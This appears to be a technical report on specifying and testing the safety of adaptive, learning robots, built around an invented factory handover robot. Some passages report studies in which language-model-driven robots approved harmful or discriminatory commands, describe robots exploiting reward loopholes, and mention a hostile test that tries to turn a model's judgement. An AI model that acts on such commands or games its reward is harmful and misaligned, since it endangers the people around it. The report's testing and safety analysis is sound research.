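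Some research favours adaptation. Janowski and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Moon and Nass in which people preferred computers whose dominance became more like their own over time to computers whose dominance stayed the same or became less like theirs. In a 2015 study by Andrist and colleagues, people with no particular interest in a puzzle worked on it longer with a robot about as extraverted as they were. Tanevska and colleagues cite some long-term evidence from a 2019 study by Ahmad and others, in which a robot's adaptive emotional feedback sustained children's engagement and helped them learn vocabulary. But learners in a 2016 study by Liew and Tan reported more motivation with a virtual tutor whose extraversion was the opposite of their own, so a system that always became more like its user would sometimes adapt in the wrong direction.

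Most of these results concern how much people enjoy an interaction and how long they continue it. That matters for a tutor or companion robot, because its user can walk away. A factory worker who takes 200 parts a day from a robot arm can't walk away, and knowing when the arm will move probably matters more to her than enjoying the interaction.

In *Designing Dynamic Robot Characters to Improve Robot-Human Communications*, Oechsner and Ullrich (2023) argue that an assistive robot needs a consistent personality to be predictable, but that its manner should also change as the user gets to know it. It should start slowly and explain a lot, then speed up and explain less. Since personality fluctuations put people off, they recommend changes too subtle to notice. This may work for conversation, but it is poor advice for a robot arm moving near someone's hands, because a worker who hasn't noticed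 that the arm is faster won't adjust her own movements. Oechsner and Ullrich present no experiment of their own and note that long-term studies of users' changing needs are lacking.

### When manner becomes movement

Impatience affects a chatbot's wording, but in the handover robot it affects how fast a metal part approaches a person. Suppose the robot leaves the factory set to pause 60 centimetres from the worker and then extend the part at 0.3 metres per second, which gives her 2 seconds before it reaches her. After a month with a quick worker who always takes the part at once, the robot pauses at 40 centimetres and moves at 0.5 metres per second, which leaves 0.8 seconds, or fewer than three control steps. A tester who changed only the distance would have measured 1.3 seconds, and one who changed only the speed would have measured 1.2. As with the conveyor belt, a tester would have had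 to change both together to find the worst case.

A more persistent robot moves its arm near her more often. If she leaves 20 parts a day untaken and the robot now offers each three times instead of once, the arm moves towards her 40 more times a day. A friendlier manner could add to the risk if it led her to trust the robot more than its performance justified.

People can also tell from a robot's manner what it is about to do. According to research reviewed by Oechsner and Ullrich, a robot should signal a handover by carrying the object close to its body and then moving it towards the person's torso. They also report that handovers are faster when the robot looks towards the place where they will happen. An adaptive system might shorten these signals for an experienced worker who no longer needs them. A colleague who covered for that worker at lunch would then face a fast robot that gave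 him little warning.

When a robot uses a language model, changing its character can change the kind of action it takes. In one of Tang and colleagues' scenes, Ella is about to leave for her exam and has forgotten her student card. A robot with a calm, structured character hands it to her. Another, described as mean, humorous and caring, blocks the door and demands to see her card. This amuses Ella in the script, but a robot that made the same joke in a factory could block an escape route.

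### Why identical robots diverge

In *Towards a Personality AI for Robots*, Luo, Ogawa and colleagues expect factories to produce batches of identical robots, each of which may need its own personality. They propose a generative personality model, which produces behaviour that differs between robots and between situations, whereas a descriptive model only describes such differences. By their definition, two copies with the same parameters have the same personality until further development makes them different.

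The number of personalities a model can produce also matters to a tester. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier system for the robot dog AIBO with just two settings, extroverted and introverted, and a tester could try both. A model with continuous trait levels can in theory produce infinitely many personalities. Luo and colleagues expect fewer in practice, partly because of how people perceive personality. But people's perception is a poor guide to safety, since two robots that seem to have the same character may still stop at different distances from a hand.

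Two handover robots that follow the same simple rule can end up behaving differently. Suppose both start at a distance of 50 centimetres from the worker. Each time the worker steps back, the robot adds 1 millimetre, and each time the worker doesn't, it subtracts 0.05 millimetres. Over 20 working days, each robot makes 4,000 handovers. One worker steps back in 10 percent of them, which adds 400 millimetres and subtracts 180, so her robot ends up at 72 centimetres. Another steps back in 2 percent, which adds 80 and subtracts 196, so her robot ends up at about 38 centimetres. Both robots followed the rule correctly, but results from one would be little help in predicting the other's behaviour.

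That calculation assumes the workers' habits stay the same, but people adapt to robots too. In the iCub study, almost everyone responded to the robot's calls at least sometimes, and the way people interacted at the end of the first session carried over into the second, even though the robot's settings had been reset. A worker whose robot comes closer may start stepping back more often, which would make the robot keep its distance again. Or she may get used to it, and the distance would keep shrinking until it reached the maker's limit. To predict the outcome, a tester would need to model both the worker and the robot.

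A memory kept in free text makes the problem much larger. If each of the handover robot's three settings had ten levels, there would be 1,000 combinations, and a tester could run each of them once in about 17 hours at one minute per handover. If the robot instead kept a 100-word note about each worker, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there would be 1,000 to the power of 100 possible notes, a 1 followed by 300 zeros. Most of these would be nonsense, but nobody could list the meaningful ones, let alone test them.

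Sentences also lack the order that numbers have. A tester can try the shortest distance, the longest and several in between, but can't arrange notes like "she laughed when the robot held the part out of reach" on a similar scale. A robot whose language model reads that note might hold the part out of reach again while she is reaching across a running machine.

### When a language model judges the person

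A language model that interprets people's behaviour may also respond to who they are. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues examined this in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024). The study appeared in a journal in October 2025, according to Robotics 24/7's *LLM-driven robots risk enacting discrimination, violence and unlawful actions*. The models they studied included GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, Gemini and Copilot, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Robot Bias and Violence*, an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities.

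One set of tests covered ordinary robot decisions, such as how close to come to a person, which facial expression to show, and how to help in a rescue or at home. The prompts mentioned characteristics such as race, disability, nationality or religion. The researchers drew on established methods for controlling robots with language models, such as SayCan, in which the model estimates how likely each action on the robot's fixed list is to advance the task. The outputs labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people as untrustworthy, but not "european" or "able-bodied" people.

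In the other set, the models received instructions in unrestricted language, some dangerous or illegal. They accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids and to commit sexual predation, and instructions containing false statements that could cause an accident. Every model approved at least one command that could lead to serious harm, as Lindahl (2025) reports for Carnegie Mellon University.

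These results come from language model outputs, and a complete robot might have other components that block a harmful command. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are also several generations old by late 2026, so current models could have quite different failure rates. But the study shows that a model can seem suitable for robot tasks and still fail in ways that a test of task success would miss. Azeem and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show a general-purpose model to be safe for all uses, it may be better to validate the robot for a particular operating domain.

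If the handover robot used a language model to decide how close to come to each worker based on their profile, it might stop 40 centimetres from one person and 80 from another in the same assembly hall because of their nationalities. Both distances could pass a collision test, so to find the fault, a tester would have to repeat the same situation, changing only the description of the worker, and compare the distances.

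## How can these robots hurt people, and what do the incidents so far show?

The handover robot could hit the worker, trap her hand, drop a part on her foot or give her the wrong part. A legged robot could also fall on her. She could also get hurt if she guessed wrongly what the robot would do next. All of this can happen with a scripted machine too, but learning makes some of it more likely.

### Ways of getting hurt

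The energy of a blow is ½mv², where m is the moving mass and v its speed. Suppose the handover robot's arm and the part it holds act like a mass of 8 kilograms. They carry 0.36 joules at the factory setting of 0.3 metres per second, and 1 joule at 0.5 metres per second, the speed the robot reached after a month with a quick worker. Adaptation has almost tripled the energy of a blow without any change to the hardware. The part's shape also matters, because the edge of a bracket concentrates that energy on a small patch of skin.

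Even a slow arm can crush the worker's hand between its gripper and a steel fixture if it keeps pushing, and an ordinary position controller pushes harder the further the arm is from its target. Scripted arms crush people in the same way, but a learned policy can also send the arm somewhere nobody planned, and a long chunk of actions could keep it pressing on her hand for seconds before the policy reacted.

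Falls are mainly a risk with humanoids, since the handover robot has a wheeled base. A 35-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 70 centimetres releases about 240 joules, 240 times the energy of the faster arm. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy, but even a fraction could break a child's bones. Legged robots can fall whether their balance software is learned or hand-written. Switching off the motors, the usual remedy for an arm, may make them fall.

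A robot can also injure someone without touching them, through the objects it handles. A half-kilogram bracket dropped from 1.2 metres hits a foot with about 6 joules of energy, and a hot casting can burn a hand even if the handover goes perfectly. A scripted arm picks up whatever is at the programmed spot, but a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model chooses the object based on how the request is worded, so an unusual phrase may be enough to make it bring a blade instead of a bracket.

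Learning probably adds most to the last danger, that a person wrongly guesses what the robot will do. A worker beside a scripted arm can learn its cycle and keep her hands away at the right moments, but a learning robot's behaviour can change after she has learned it. For example, the robot may have waited for three weeks while she cleared the fixture. If an overnight update or a small rise in persistence then changes how long it waits, she may still reach in expecting the old wait.

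### Kicks at public shows

Most of the publicly known injuries from humanoids happened at shows in China. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, kicked a boy in the abdomen. *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database identifies the robot as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and notes that nobody has established the exact cause. The boy was not seriously hurt, though his mother complained that staff reacted slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, reports that the park had put up no solid barrier and many children were standing close.

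It is unclear who or what selected the kick. The AI Incident Database lists teleoperation among the systems allegedly involved, whereas Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes such shows as programmed routines. Neither explanation requires a learned decision. A robot playing back a stored spinning kick will complete it even if a child has leaned in, unless something detects the child and stops the robot. Lim also puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons, comparing it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object. But 100 newtons is roughly the weight of such an object at rest. The peak force of a kick depends on the leg's speed and mass and on how quickly the struck person's body stops it, so the comparison is a poor guide to the possible injury.

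In an earlier case, about which more is known, a humanoid at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit on 12 November 2025. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*. Her family said that a staff member was controlling the robot with a remote when it suddenly moved forward and kicked. A museum official said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. Local authorities later said that staff were still testing and rehearsing the show, which had not officially opened, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026).

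The official explanation is therefore operator error, which may well be right, but it doesn't consider the software's role. It is unclear from the family's description whether the operator commanded the step forward or the robot's balance controller initiated it. When reporters asked the operating company whether it had modified the Unitree robot, the company replied only that it provided operating services. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, but 中国新闻周刊 reports that nobody produced any.

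Several other cases are even less well documented. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path at a shopping centre in Chengdu and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered bruising. Lim mentions a G1 that injured a child with its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi in March. At a school sports day in Xinjiang, a robot tripped and then kicked from the ground while the performers backed away. NDTV attributes the fall to confusion at the number of people but gives no evidence. The video would look much the same if the robot had kept running a stored routine after it fell.

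OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes the case most likely to involve learning. The G1 was copying a person's movements during a test when it kicked an engineer and caused him pain. Software had to convert the person's movements into the robot's own, and developers often train such software by reinforcement learning. But if the person had just kicked, the robot copied the kick correctly and the engineer was standing in the wrong place. The entry is a short AI-generated summary, without enough detail to tell whether that is what happened.

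### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Much less is known about incidents inside companies than about injuries at shows, where spectators can film them. The most detailed claims come from a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, the American maker of the Figure 02 robot that worked at BMW's plant. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it had dismissed him for raising safety concerns.

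Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* details Gruendel's complaint. He claims that in impact tests in July 2025 the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced twenty times the force at which people feel pain. By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing next to it and leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep in the stainless-steel door.

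Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. No court had ruled on the allegations when these accounts appeared.

Even if the force figures are accurate, they indicate only how severe an impact could be, and a scripted robot with the same motors could hit just as hard. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how often the policy produces such a movement near a person. The refrigerator incident is more relevant to that question, but a bad action from the policy, a faulty sensor, a wrong command or a wrong statistics file could each have caused the punch, and Gizmodo's account of the complaint doesn't identify which.

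Gruendel also says that Figure had no formal safety procedures, risk assessment or incident-reporting system when he joined, and that he later worried that near misses were going untracked. He alleges that the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, disliked written product requirements. If he is right, testers would have had little to judge a run against and no count of near misses.

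### Figures for conventional robots

Statistics are better for conventional industrial robots because employers have to report serious accidents at work. In *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 83 percent of them. In 78 percent, a robot struck the worker, often during maintenance, which requires someone to go inside the safety fence around the robot.

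Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace*, found 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that American employers reported between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. The handover robot has both an arm and a moving base, so it could cause either set of injuries.

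Given the dates of the incidents, most of these machines probably followed scripts, so robots were crushing and striking people long before they began to learn. The numbers are small partly because fences kept most people away, and workers lose that protection when a robot hands them parts. Neither count gives a risk per hour, because nobody recorded how long people worked near the robots.

### Has learned behaviour injured anyone?

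No one has publicly shown that learned or adapted behaviour caused the injury in any of the humanoid cases above. This is weak evidence that such behaviour is safe, because humanoids are still rare outside laboratories and showrooms, and the information needed to connect an injury to learning is usually missing.

Remote operation makes the cause of an incident especially hard to find. An operator may press a button for a kick, a stored routine may supply the leg movement, and a learned controller may adjust every joint to keep the robot upright. If the foot lands 20 centimetres further forward than in rehearsal, any of the three could be responsible. Labels such as "remotely controlled" and "AI robot" therefore don't establish whether learned behaviour was the cause. To find out, an investigator would need the operator's commands, the software version, the settings and the sensor data from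 the seconds before the kick.

Adaptation can be even harder to detect, because it doesn't look like a fault. Suppose the handover robot has learned to work closer and faster during its month with the quick worker, and its arm hits her wrist. The factory restarts the robot with the settings it was delivered with and repeats the handover. The arm moves slowly and keeps its original distance, so every test passes, and investigators blame the worker for reaching in too early. Unless the robot stored its settings at the time of the accident, nobody can show otherwise.

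Many incidents may never become public. The Xiangyang injury took more than nine months to reach the news, and the parties then settled on undisclosed terms. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) dates from the end of August 2026, so counting injuries by the date of such entries would put this one in the wrong year. Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 want reporting of robot accidents in public places to be mandatory. A manager of robot shows told the magazine that the industry has no common standard, and that barriers, safety staff and age limits depend entirely on the operator's discipline.

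Incident databases can also make learning look more dangerous than the evidence warrants. The OECD monitor classifies the Xiangyang robot as an AI system because it can perform martial arts moves, but a robot can perform them from a stored routine. A count of "AI incidents" therefore combines incidents involving remotely controlled robots, scripted robots and robots running learned policies.

### Trusting a robot too much

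Some injuries will depend on what people believe about the robot. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) reports the classic experiment. A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, performing badly for half of them. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it fail, although they could have left by the door they came in through. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

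The participants had little time and may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger, so the result doesn't apply directly to a factory. But it suggests that seeing a robot fail once is not enough to make people cautious.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, reports a similar effect without smoke or alarms. Participants identified targets in a simulated drone mission, then received random advice from a robot on each choice. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. Both experiments tested trust in a robot's advice, which is a different judgement from a worker's trust that a robot arm will stop in time.

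She also has more experience to go on, but that experience can mislead her. Suppose the handover robot makes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 handovers. After 20 working days she has taken part in 4,000, and the probability that she has seen no such movement is (1 − 1/10,000)^4,000, or about 67 percent. Workers who have seen nothing go wrong might reasonably stop watching the arm, and they would then be slower to pull a hand away when a dangerous movement came.

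## How can acceptable behaviour be written down so that it can be tested?

A worker who has stopped watching the robot arm depends on limits set in advance, and a tester can check those limits only if they are precise. Analysts set testable limits in four steps. They first list what could hurt someone. For each hazard, they then state what the robot must do about it (the safety requirement), replace the vague words in that statement with quantities (the measurable condition), and choose a procedure for deciding from a recording whether the condition was met (the test oracle).

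### From a hazard to a rule

In a hazard analysis, analysts go through the robot's job phase by phase, including cleaning and breakdowns, and ask how each phase could injure someone. For the handover robot, they might note that its hand could strike the worker while bringing her a bracket. They estimate how likely and how severe the injury is, and look for a design change to remove the hazard, such as a lighter arm. If some danger remains, they write a requirement, for example that the robot must move its hand slowly near people.

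Nobody can test that requirement yet, because "slowly" and "near" have no fixed meaning. A measurable version would require the hand to move at 0.25 metres per second or less whenever a person is less than 1.0 metre away. (Whether 1.0 metre leaves the arm enough time to stop is a separate question.) Even this version needs some definitions. For instance, if the robot is carrying a long pipe, testers should measure the distance from the end of the pipe, not the gripper. The oracle can then be a short program that reads the recorded distances and speeds and fails the run if any reading breaks the rule.

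Other hazards lead to other kinds of rule. The figures below are invented, like the robot.

| Hazard | Safety requirement | Measurable condition | What the oracle reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part falls on the worker's foot | Let go only when she has hold of it | The gripper opens only after she has pulled with at least 5 newtons for 0.3 seconds | Force sensor, gripper log |
| The gripper traps her hand against a fixture | Stop pushing against an obstacle | Any contact force above 50 newtons drops below 50 within 0.5 seconds | Force sensor |
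| She reaches in, expecting the robot to wait as long as it used to | Don't change the wait without warning | The wait stays within 0.5 seconds of the previous day's average unless the robot has announced a change | Time log, announcements |

A hazard that nobody lists never gets a rule, and a robot can satisfy a rule while the hazard it was written for remains. For example, pressing the part against the worker's glove, as described earlier, could also satisfy the 5-newton rule. Recording which hazard each rule came from helps anyone who later changes the rule check that it still covers that hazard.

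### What tasks, rewards and demonstrations leave out

A person told to "hand over the part" would know not to throw it or hold it out sharp end first. But the instruction doesn't specify a speed or distance, or what to do if the worker isn't ready. Most robot benchmarks have a similar gap because they check only the final state. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated runs in which a robot dropped an object beside a cabinet and then pushed it inside by closing the door. The benchmark counted these runs as successes because the object ended up in the right place.

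A reward function is numerical, but it adds good and bad results together, so a robot can make up for a bad result with a good one. Suppose the handover robot earns 1 point for a delivered part and loses 0.002 per step and 0.1 for bumping the worker's hand. A route that is 60 steps shorter gains 0.12, so it scores better even if the robot bumps her every time. A safety rule should not allow that trade-off. Robots can also exploit loopholes in a reward, as described earlier.

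Demonstrations show what people did but not which parts of it mattered. If every demonstrator approached from the left, the reason could be safety or a cabinet on the right. If the hand never moved faster than 0.2 metres per second near a person, nobody can tell from the recordings whether 0.3 would have been acceptable. The recordings can help someone draft a rule by showing what speeds experienced people choose, but they don't determine where the limit should be.

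### A rule in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as distance, speed and force. It joins conditions on these quantities with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators such as "always" and "at some point in the last second". Let d be the distance in metres between the robot's hand and the nearest person, and v the hand's speed in metres per second. The rule is then:

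always (if d < 1.0, then v ≤ 0.25)

A tester can calculate a score from such a rule, called its robustness, which Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, use to evaluate robot policies. A positive score means that the run satisfied the rule and a negative score means that it broke the rule. The size of the score shows by how much. For this rule,

robustness = minimum over time of max(d − 1.0, 0.25 − v)

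At any moment, it is enough for the person to be far away or for the hand to be slow, so the larger of the two margins counts. The minimum then picks out the worst moment of the run. Suppose a run has three readings:

| d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 1.0 | 0.25 − v | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

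The run scores −0.05, which is a violation, because in the third reading the person was within a metre and the hand was moving 0.05 metres per second too fast. The hand moved fastest in the first reading, but the person was 1.4 metres away then.

The handover robot would break this rule with its factory settings. Its factory approach, from 60 centimetres at 0.3 metres per second, also scores −0.05, and the approach it adopted with the quick worker, from 40 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second, scores −0.25. The maker would have to slow the approach or justify a different limit, and it is better to find this out by calculation before anyone works beside the robot.

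The formula compares metres with metres per second, which doesn't affect the sign of the score but can make its size misleading. Suppose the person is 0.99 metres away and the hand is moving at 0.50 metres per second, twice the limit. The score is max(−0.01, −0.25) = −0.01, which looks like a very slight violation. If the distance were in centimetres, the same moment would score max(−1, −0.25) = −0.25. Testers can remove the units by dividing each margin by a reference amount, such as 0.1 metres and 0.05 metres per second, but they have to decide how much distance is equivalent to how much speed. It may be simpler to use the combined score only for pass or fail and to look at the two margins separately.

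The recording also needs frequent readings. If it takes one per control step, which is every 0.3 seconds, a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres between readings, and the log could miss a short burst of speed.

### Scoring runs with SPECOLA

The software SPECOLA connects rules of this kind to a simulator. It lists the quantities the simulator can supply, such as object positions and contact forces. The tester writes rules about these quantities, and SPECOLA checks that the names in them match the scene, then calculates the robustness of each rule after every action. Mensah and Kress-Gazit provide connections to nine simulators and benchmarks. On 36 tasks from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that Tai also used, monitoring made the control loop about 18 percent slower and did not change the robot's actions.

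The scores can show that a difference in success rates means little. In one LIBERO task, a robot had to put two mugs on two plates, and the benchmark required each mug to be within 30 millimetres of its plate's centre. A policy called VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 runs and π0.5 in 45. But all five of π0.5's failures missed the threshold by less than 4 millimetres, with both mugs standing on their plates. Mensah and Kress-Gazit argue that these runs were also successes by the wording of the instruction, which would make the two policies equal.

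The benchmark stopped each run as soon as the robot reached the goal, so a success did not show that the goal would last. Mensah and Kress-Gazit repeated 47 successful runs of another policy and let each continue for one more second. The goal held for the whole second in only 16 of them. In one run, the mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, which then lifted it again. A handover robot could likewise touch the worker's palm with a part, be scored as successful, and then pull the part away.

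SPECOLA can also check rules unrelated to the goal. For a task that involved switching on a stove, Mensah and Kress-Gazit wrote a rule that no contact force on the robot may exceed 140 newtons, following ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. One policy exceeded the limit in 42 of its 49 successful runs and another in 47 of 50, always while a finger was pressing the stove button. Some presses were brief and others lasted longer, so they wrote a more detailed rule that the force must stay below 280 newtons and, if it rises above 140, must drop back below 140 within half a second. The two policies broke this rule in 15 and 12 of their successful runs.

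A stove button can't be injured, so many of the original violations may reflect a poorly chosen rule more than a dangerous robot. Separate limits for contact with people and contact with fixtures would make sense for the handover robot. Testers who rewrite a rule after seeing the results should justify the new figures from the hazard. Otherwise they could keep loosening the rule until the robot passed.

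So far SPECOLA works only in simulation, where the software has the exact position of everything. On a physical robot, a camera that overestimated distances by 5 centimetres would place a person 0.97 metres away at 1.02 metres, and the oracle would fail to flag a fast-moving hand.

### Generating test oracles with MANGO

With SPECOLA, somebody still has to write each rule. Valle, Ali and colleagues built MANGO to generate test oracles for VLAs automatically from natural-language instructions. Given the instruction "store the bottle of water in the fridge", it should produce a check that the robot opens the fridge and picks up the bottle, in either order, then puts the bottle inside, and then closes the door. When a run fails, the tester can see which step went wrong.

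MANGO first breaks a set of example instructions into reusable steps, such as "pick up" and "place". It then writes a check for each step using functions that the simulator provides, such as one that reports whether an object is inside a container. Finally, it combines these checks into an oracle for each instruction. At each of these three stages, one AI model writes a draft, others review it, and another accepts it or sends it back with corrections. In one example, the draft check for "pick up" tested only whether the object was high enough, and the review found that the check could also pass if something knocked the object upwards without the robot holding it.

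The reviews take time but seem worthwhile. The simulator could run 79 percent of MANGO's oracles for ten long LIBERO tasks and 93 percent of those for 24 household tasks with a simulated humanoid. When a single model did each stage without review, the figures were 11 percent and 1 percent.

Valle and colleagues then compared the working oracles with the benchmarks' own handwritten ones over 2,814 runs, and the two agreed in 91 percent. The handwritten oracles also make mistakes, so this figure does not measure accuracy, and the 263 disagreements are more informative.

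In 166 of these, MANGO's oracle failed a run that the benchmark had passed. MANGO caused 93 of them by filling in a simulator function wrongly, for example by naming the wrong object. Unrealistic physics in the simulator caused another 38. The rest were real failures that the benchmark had missed, such as a closing door pushing a bottle into a cabinet. The paper reports 48 of these, but the figures in its table allow for only 35.

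In the other 97 disagreements, MANGO's oracle passed a run that the benchmark had failed. Valle and colleagues blame the simulator for these as well. In about half of them, an object bounced out of its container after the robot had put it in, which they say would not happen in reality. They may be right, but the cases also show a weakness in the method. MANGO's oracles check that each step happened, but they don't check that its result lasted unless someone adds a further check, so a run might pass even if a bracket reached the worker's hand and then fell on the floor.

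MANGO's oracles identified the failed step in 78 percent of 336 failed runs that the researchers checked on video. The figure was 50 percent on the first attempt, partly because a simulator function measured height from the ground instead of the table and so reported objects lying on the table as lifted. Oracles are software too, so testers need to test them before relying on their results.

MANGO also doesn't cover contact forces or collisions unless someone supplies rules and measurements for them. It could check whether the handover robot delivered the right bracket, but a tester would still need the 1.0 metre rule to tell whether the arm approached too fast.

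### Rules in plain language

Many kinds of harm, such as a robot giving a child hot coffee or putting a soft toy on a stove, are obvious to people but too numerous to list in full or turn into formulas. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) instead uses a set of rules in ordinary language, called a robot constitution. A model receives the constitution, an instruction, a description of the situation and often a picture, and classifies the instruction as breaking a rule or not.

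People can write a constitution by hand, but the researchers also generated many automatically. Their software added dangers, such as a chainsaw on a table, to photographs of homes and offices, and a language model wrote rules to prevent the accidents these could cause. The model could then improve a rule by inventing a situation in which following it would be wrong and amending the rule. One of the generated rules is "I should pass objects to humans safely and respectfully." This covers far more than the 1.0 metre rule, including things nobody thought of, but the model has to interpret "safely" each time.

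The researchers compared the model's judgements with people's on the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6 percent of the time without a constitution and 87.7 percent with the top-ranked one, which still left about one case in eight misjudged. The rules may not account for all of the improvement, because the model without a constitution was asked a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. The paper's headline figure of 84.3 percent is lower because it averages in a second test, in which the researchers told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution.

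The top-ranked constitution is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, so few people would check it. A two-rule constitution of 929 characters scored slightly higher in the normal test, at 88.8 percent, but scored only 61.3 percent in the hostile test, compared with 80.9 percent for the long constitution. Detailed rules therefore seem to help mainly when something has tampered with the model's judgement.

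In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item, and to cutting an egg because this would harm a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the first objection as a failure of common sense and the second as a moral question on which people disagree. They also write that their constitutions are for research and not for robots that need safety guarantees.

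Newer models did well on some of these questions and badly on others. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on a second version of the benchmark, based partly on American hospital reports. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3 percent when picking the most likely injury in a written scene from four options. The best models scored only 74 percent when judging how an action would affect the danger. In another test, the models received a physical limit, such as the maximum weight the robot could lift, and had to point to suitable objects in a picture. Even the best model broke the limit in 38.6 percent of cases. Developers have since replaced these models, and current ones may do better, but testers can't assume that a model will respect a limit because it can name a danger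 correctly.

For the handover robot, a constitution would be more useful for judging requests, such as "bring me the part from the oven", than for judging movements. The instruction "hand over the bracket" is harmless, so the model would approve it whether the arm then moved at 0.2 or 2 metres per second.

### Relations between runs

Sometimes nobody can define the right behaviour for a single run, but people can agree on how two runs should compare. For the handover robot, one such rule could be that a more patient setting, with a slower pace and fewer repeated offers, must never bring the hand closer to the worker. A tester would run the same scene twice, changing only this setting, and compare the smallest distance between hand and worker in each run. If the hand came within 52 centimetres at the impatient setting and 47 at the patient one, the robot would fail, even if both distances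 were allowed. Repeating a scene with only the worker's nationality changed, as suggested earlier, is a test of the same kind.

Metamorphic testing checks whether a robot's behaviour before and after a change to its input is related in the expected way. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, tried it on five vision-language-action models with two simulated robots. Three of their relations required the robot's path to stay about the same when they replaced a verb with a synonym, changed the brightness or added an irrelevant object. The other two required the path to change when they put "don't" at the start of the instruction or moved the target object. They compared paths using the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back.

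They applied each of the five changes to 1,864 successful runs, which gave 9,320 pairs. With a tolerance of 20 centimetres, 1,991 pairs broke a relation although the benchmark's goal check found nothing wrong. In another 1,776 pairs only the goal check found a failure, and in 2,519 both did. Goal checks mostly caught unfinished tasks and steps in the wrong order, while relations revealed more collisions, unsteady movements and needless detours. Adding an irrelevant object caused the most violations in most of the tests.

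These counts depend heavily on the tolerance. The number of violations that only the relations found rose to 3,527 at 10 centimetres and fell to 882 at 30 centimetres. Valle and colleagues chose 20 centimetres because it was about the median difference in their preliminary results, so roughly half of all pairs broke a relation, as would be expected. A broken relation may also be harmless, since a robot could reach round the other side of an object and do the job just as well. For a safety test, the tester should base the tolerance on the hazard, after repeating identical runs to see how much the path varies between them.

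Another weakness of relations is that a robot can satisfy them while being consistently wrong. The patience relation would hold even if the hand came within 5 centimetres of the worker's face at both settings, so it can only supplement a fixed minimum distance.

### Judgement by people

Politeness and a suitable manner depend on how people experience the robot. The handover robot could keep to every limit on speed and distance and still seem rude, for instance by holding out the next part while the worker was talking to a colleague. The most direct way to find out whether its behaviour seems polite and suitable is to ask the people who work with it.

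Describing failures takes time. Two experts in the study of relations each spent about an hour and a half describing 192 failures, or 28 seconds per failure. At that rate, describing all 7,899 failures in the study would have taken each of them about 62 hours. People also miss things, as the participants in the iCub study and the person judging the robot claw did, so testers should keep the logs as well as the ratings.

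People also disagree with each other. Jindal and colleagues asked five people to judge each written scene and each video, and dropped the cases on which they agreed too little. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs a correct answer to each question, but the models' scores therefore don't cover the most disputed cases. In a factory, such disagreement is useful to know about. If three of five workers find the robot's approach comfortable and two find it threatening, a majority vote would approve it even though those two have to work beside the robot every day.

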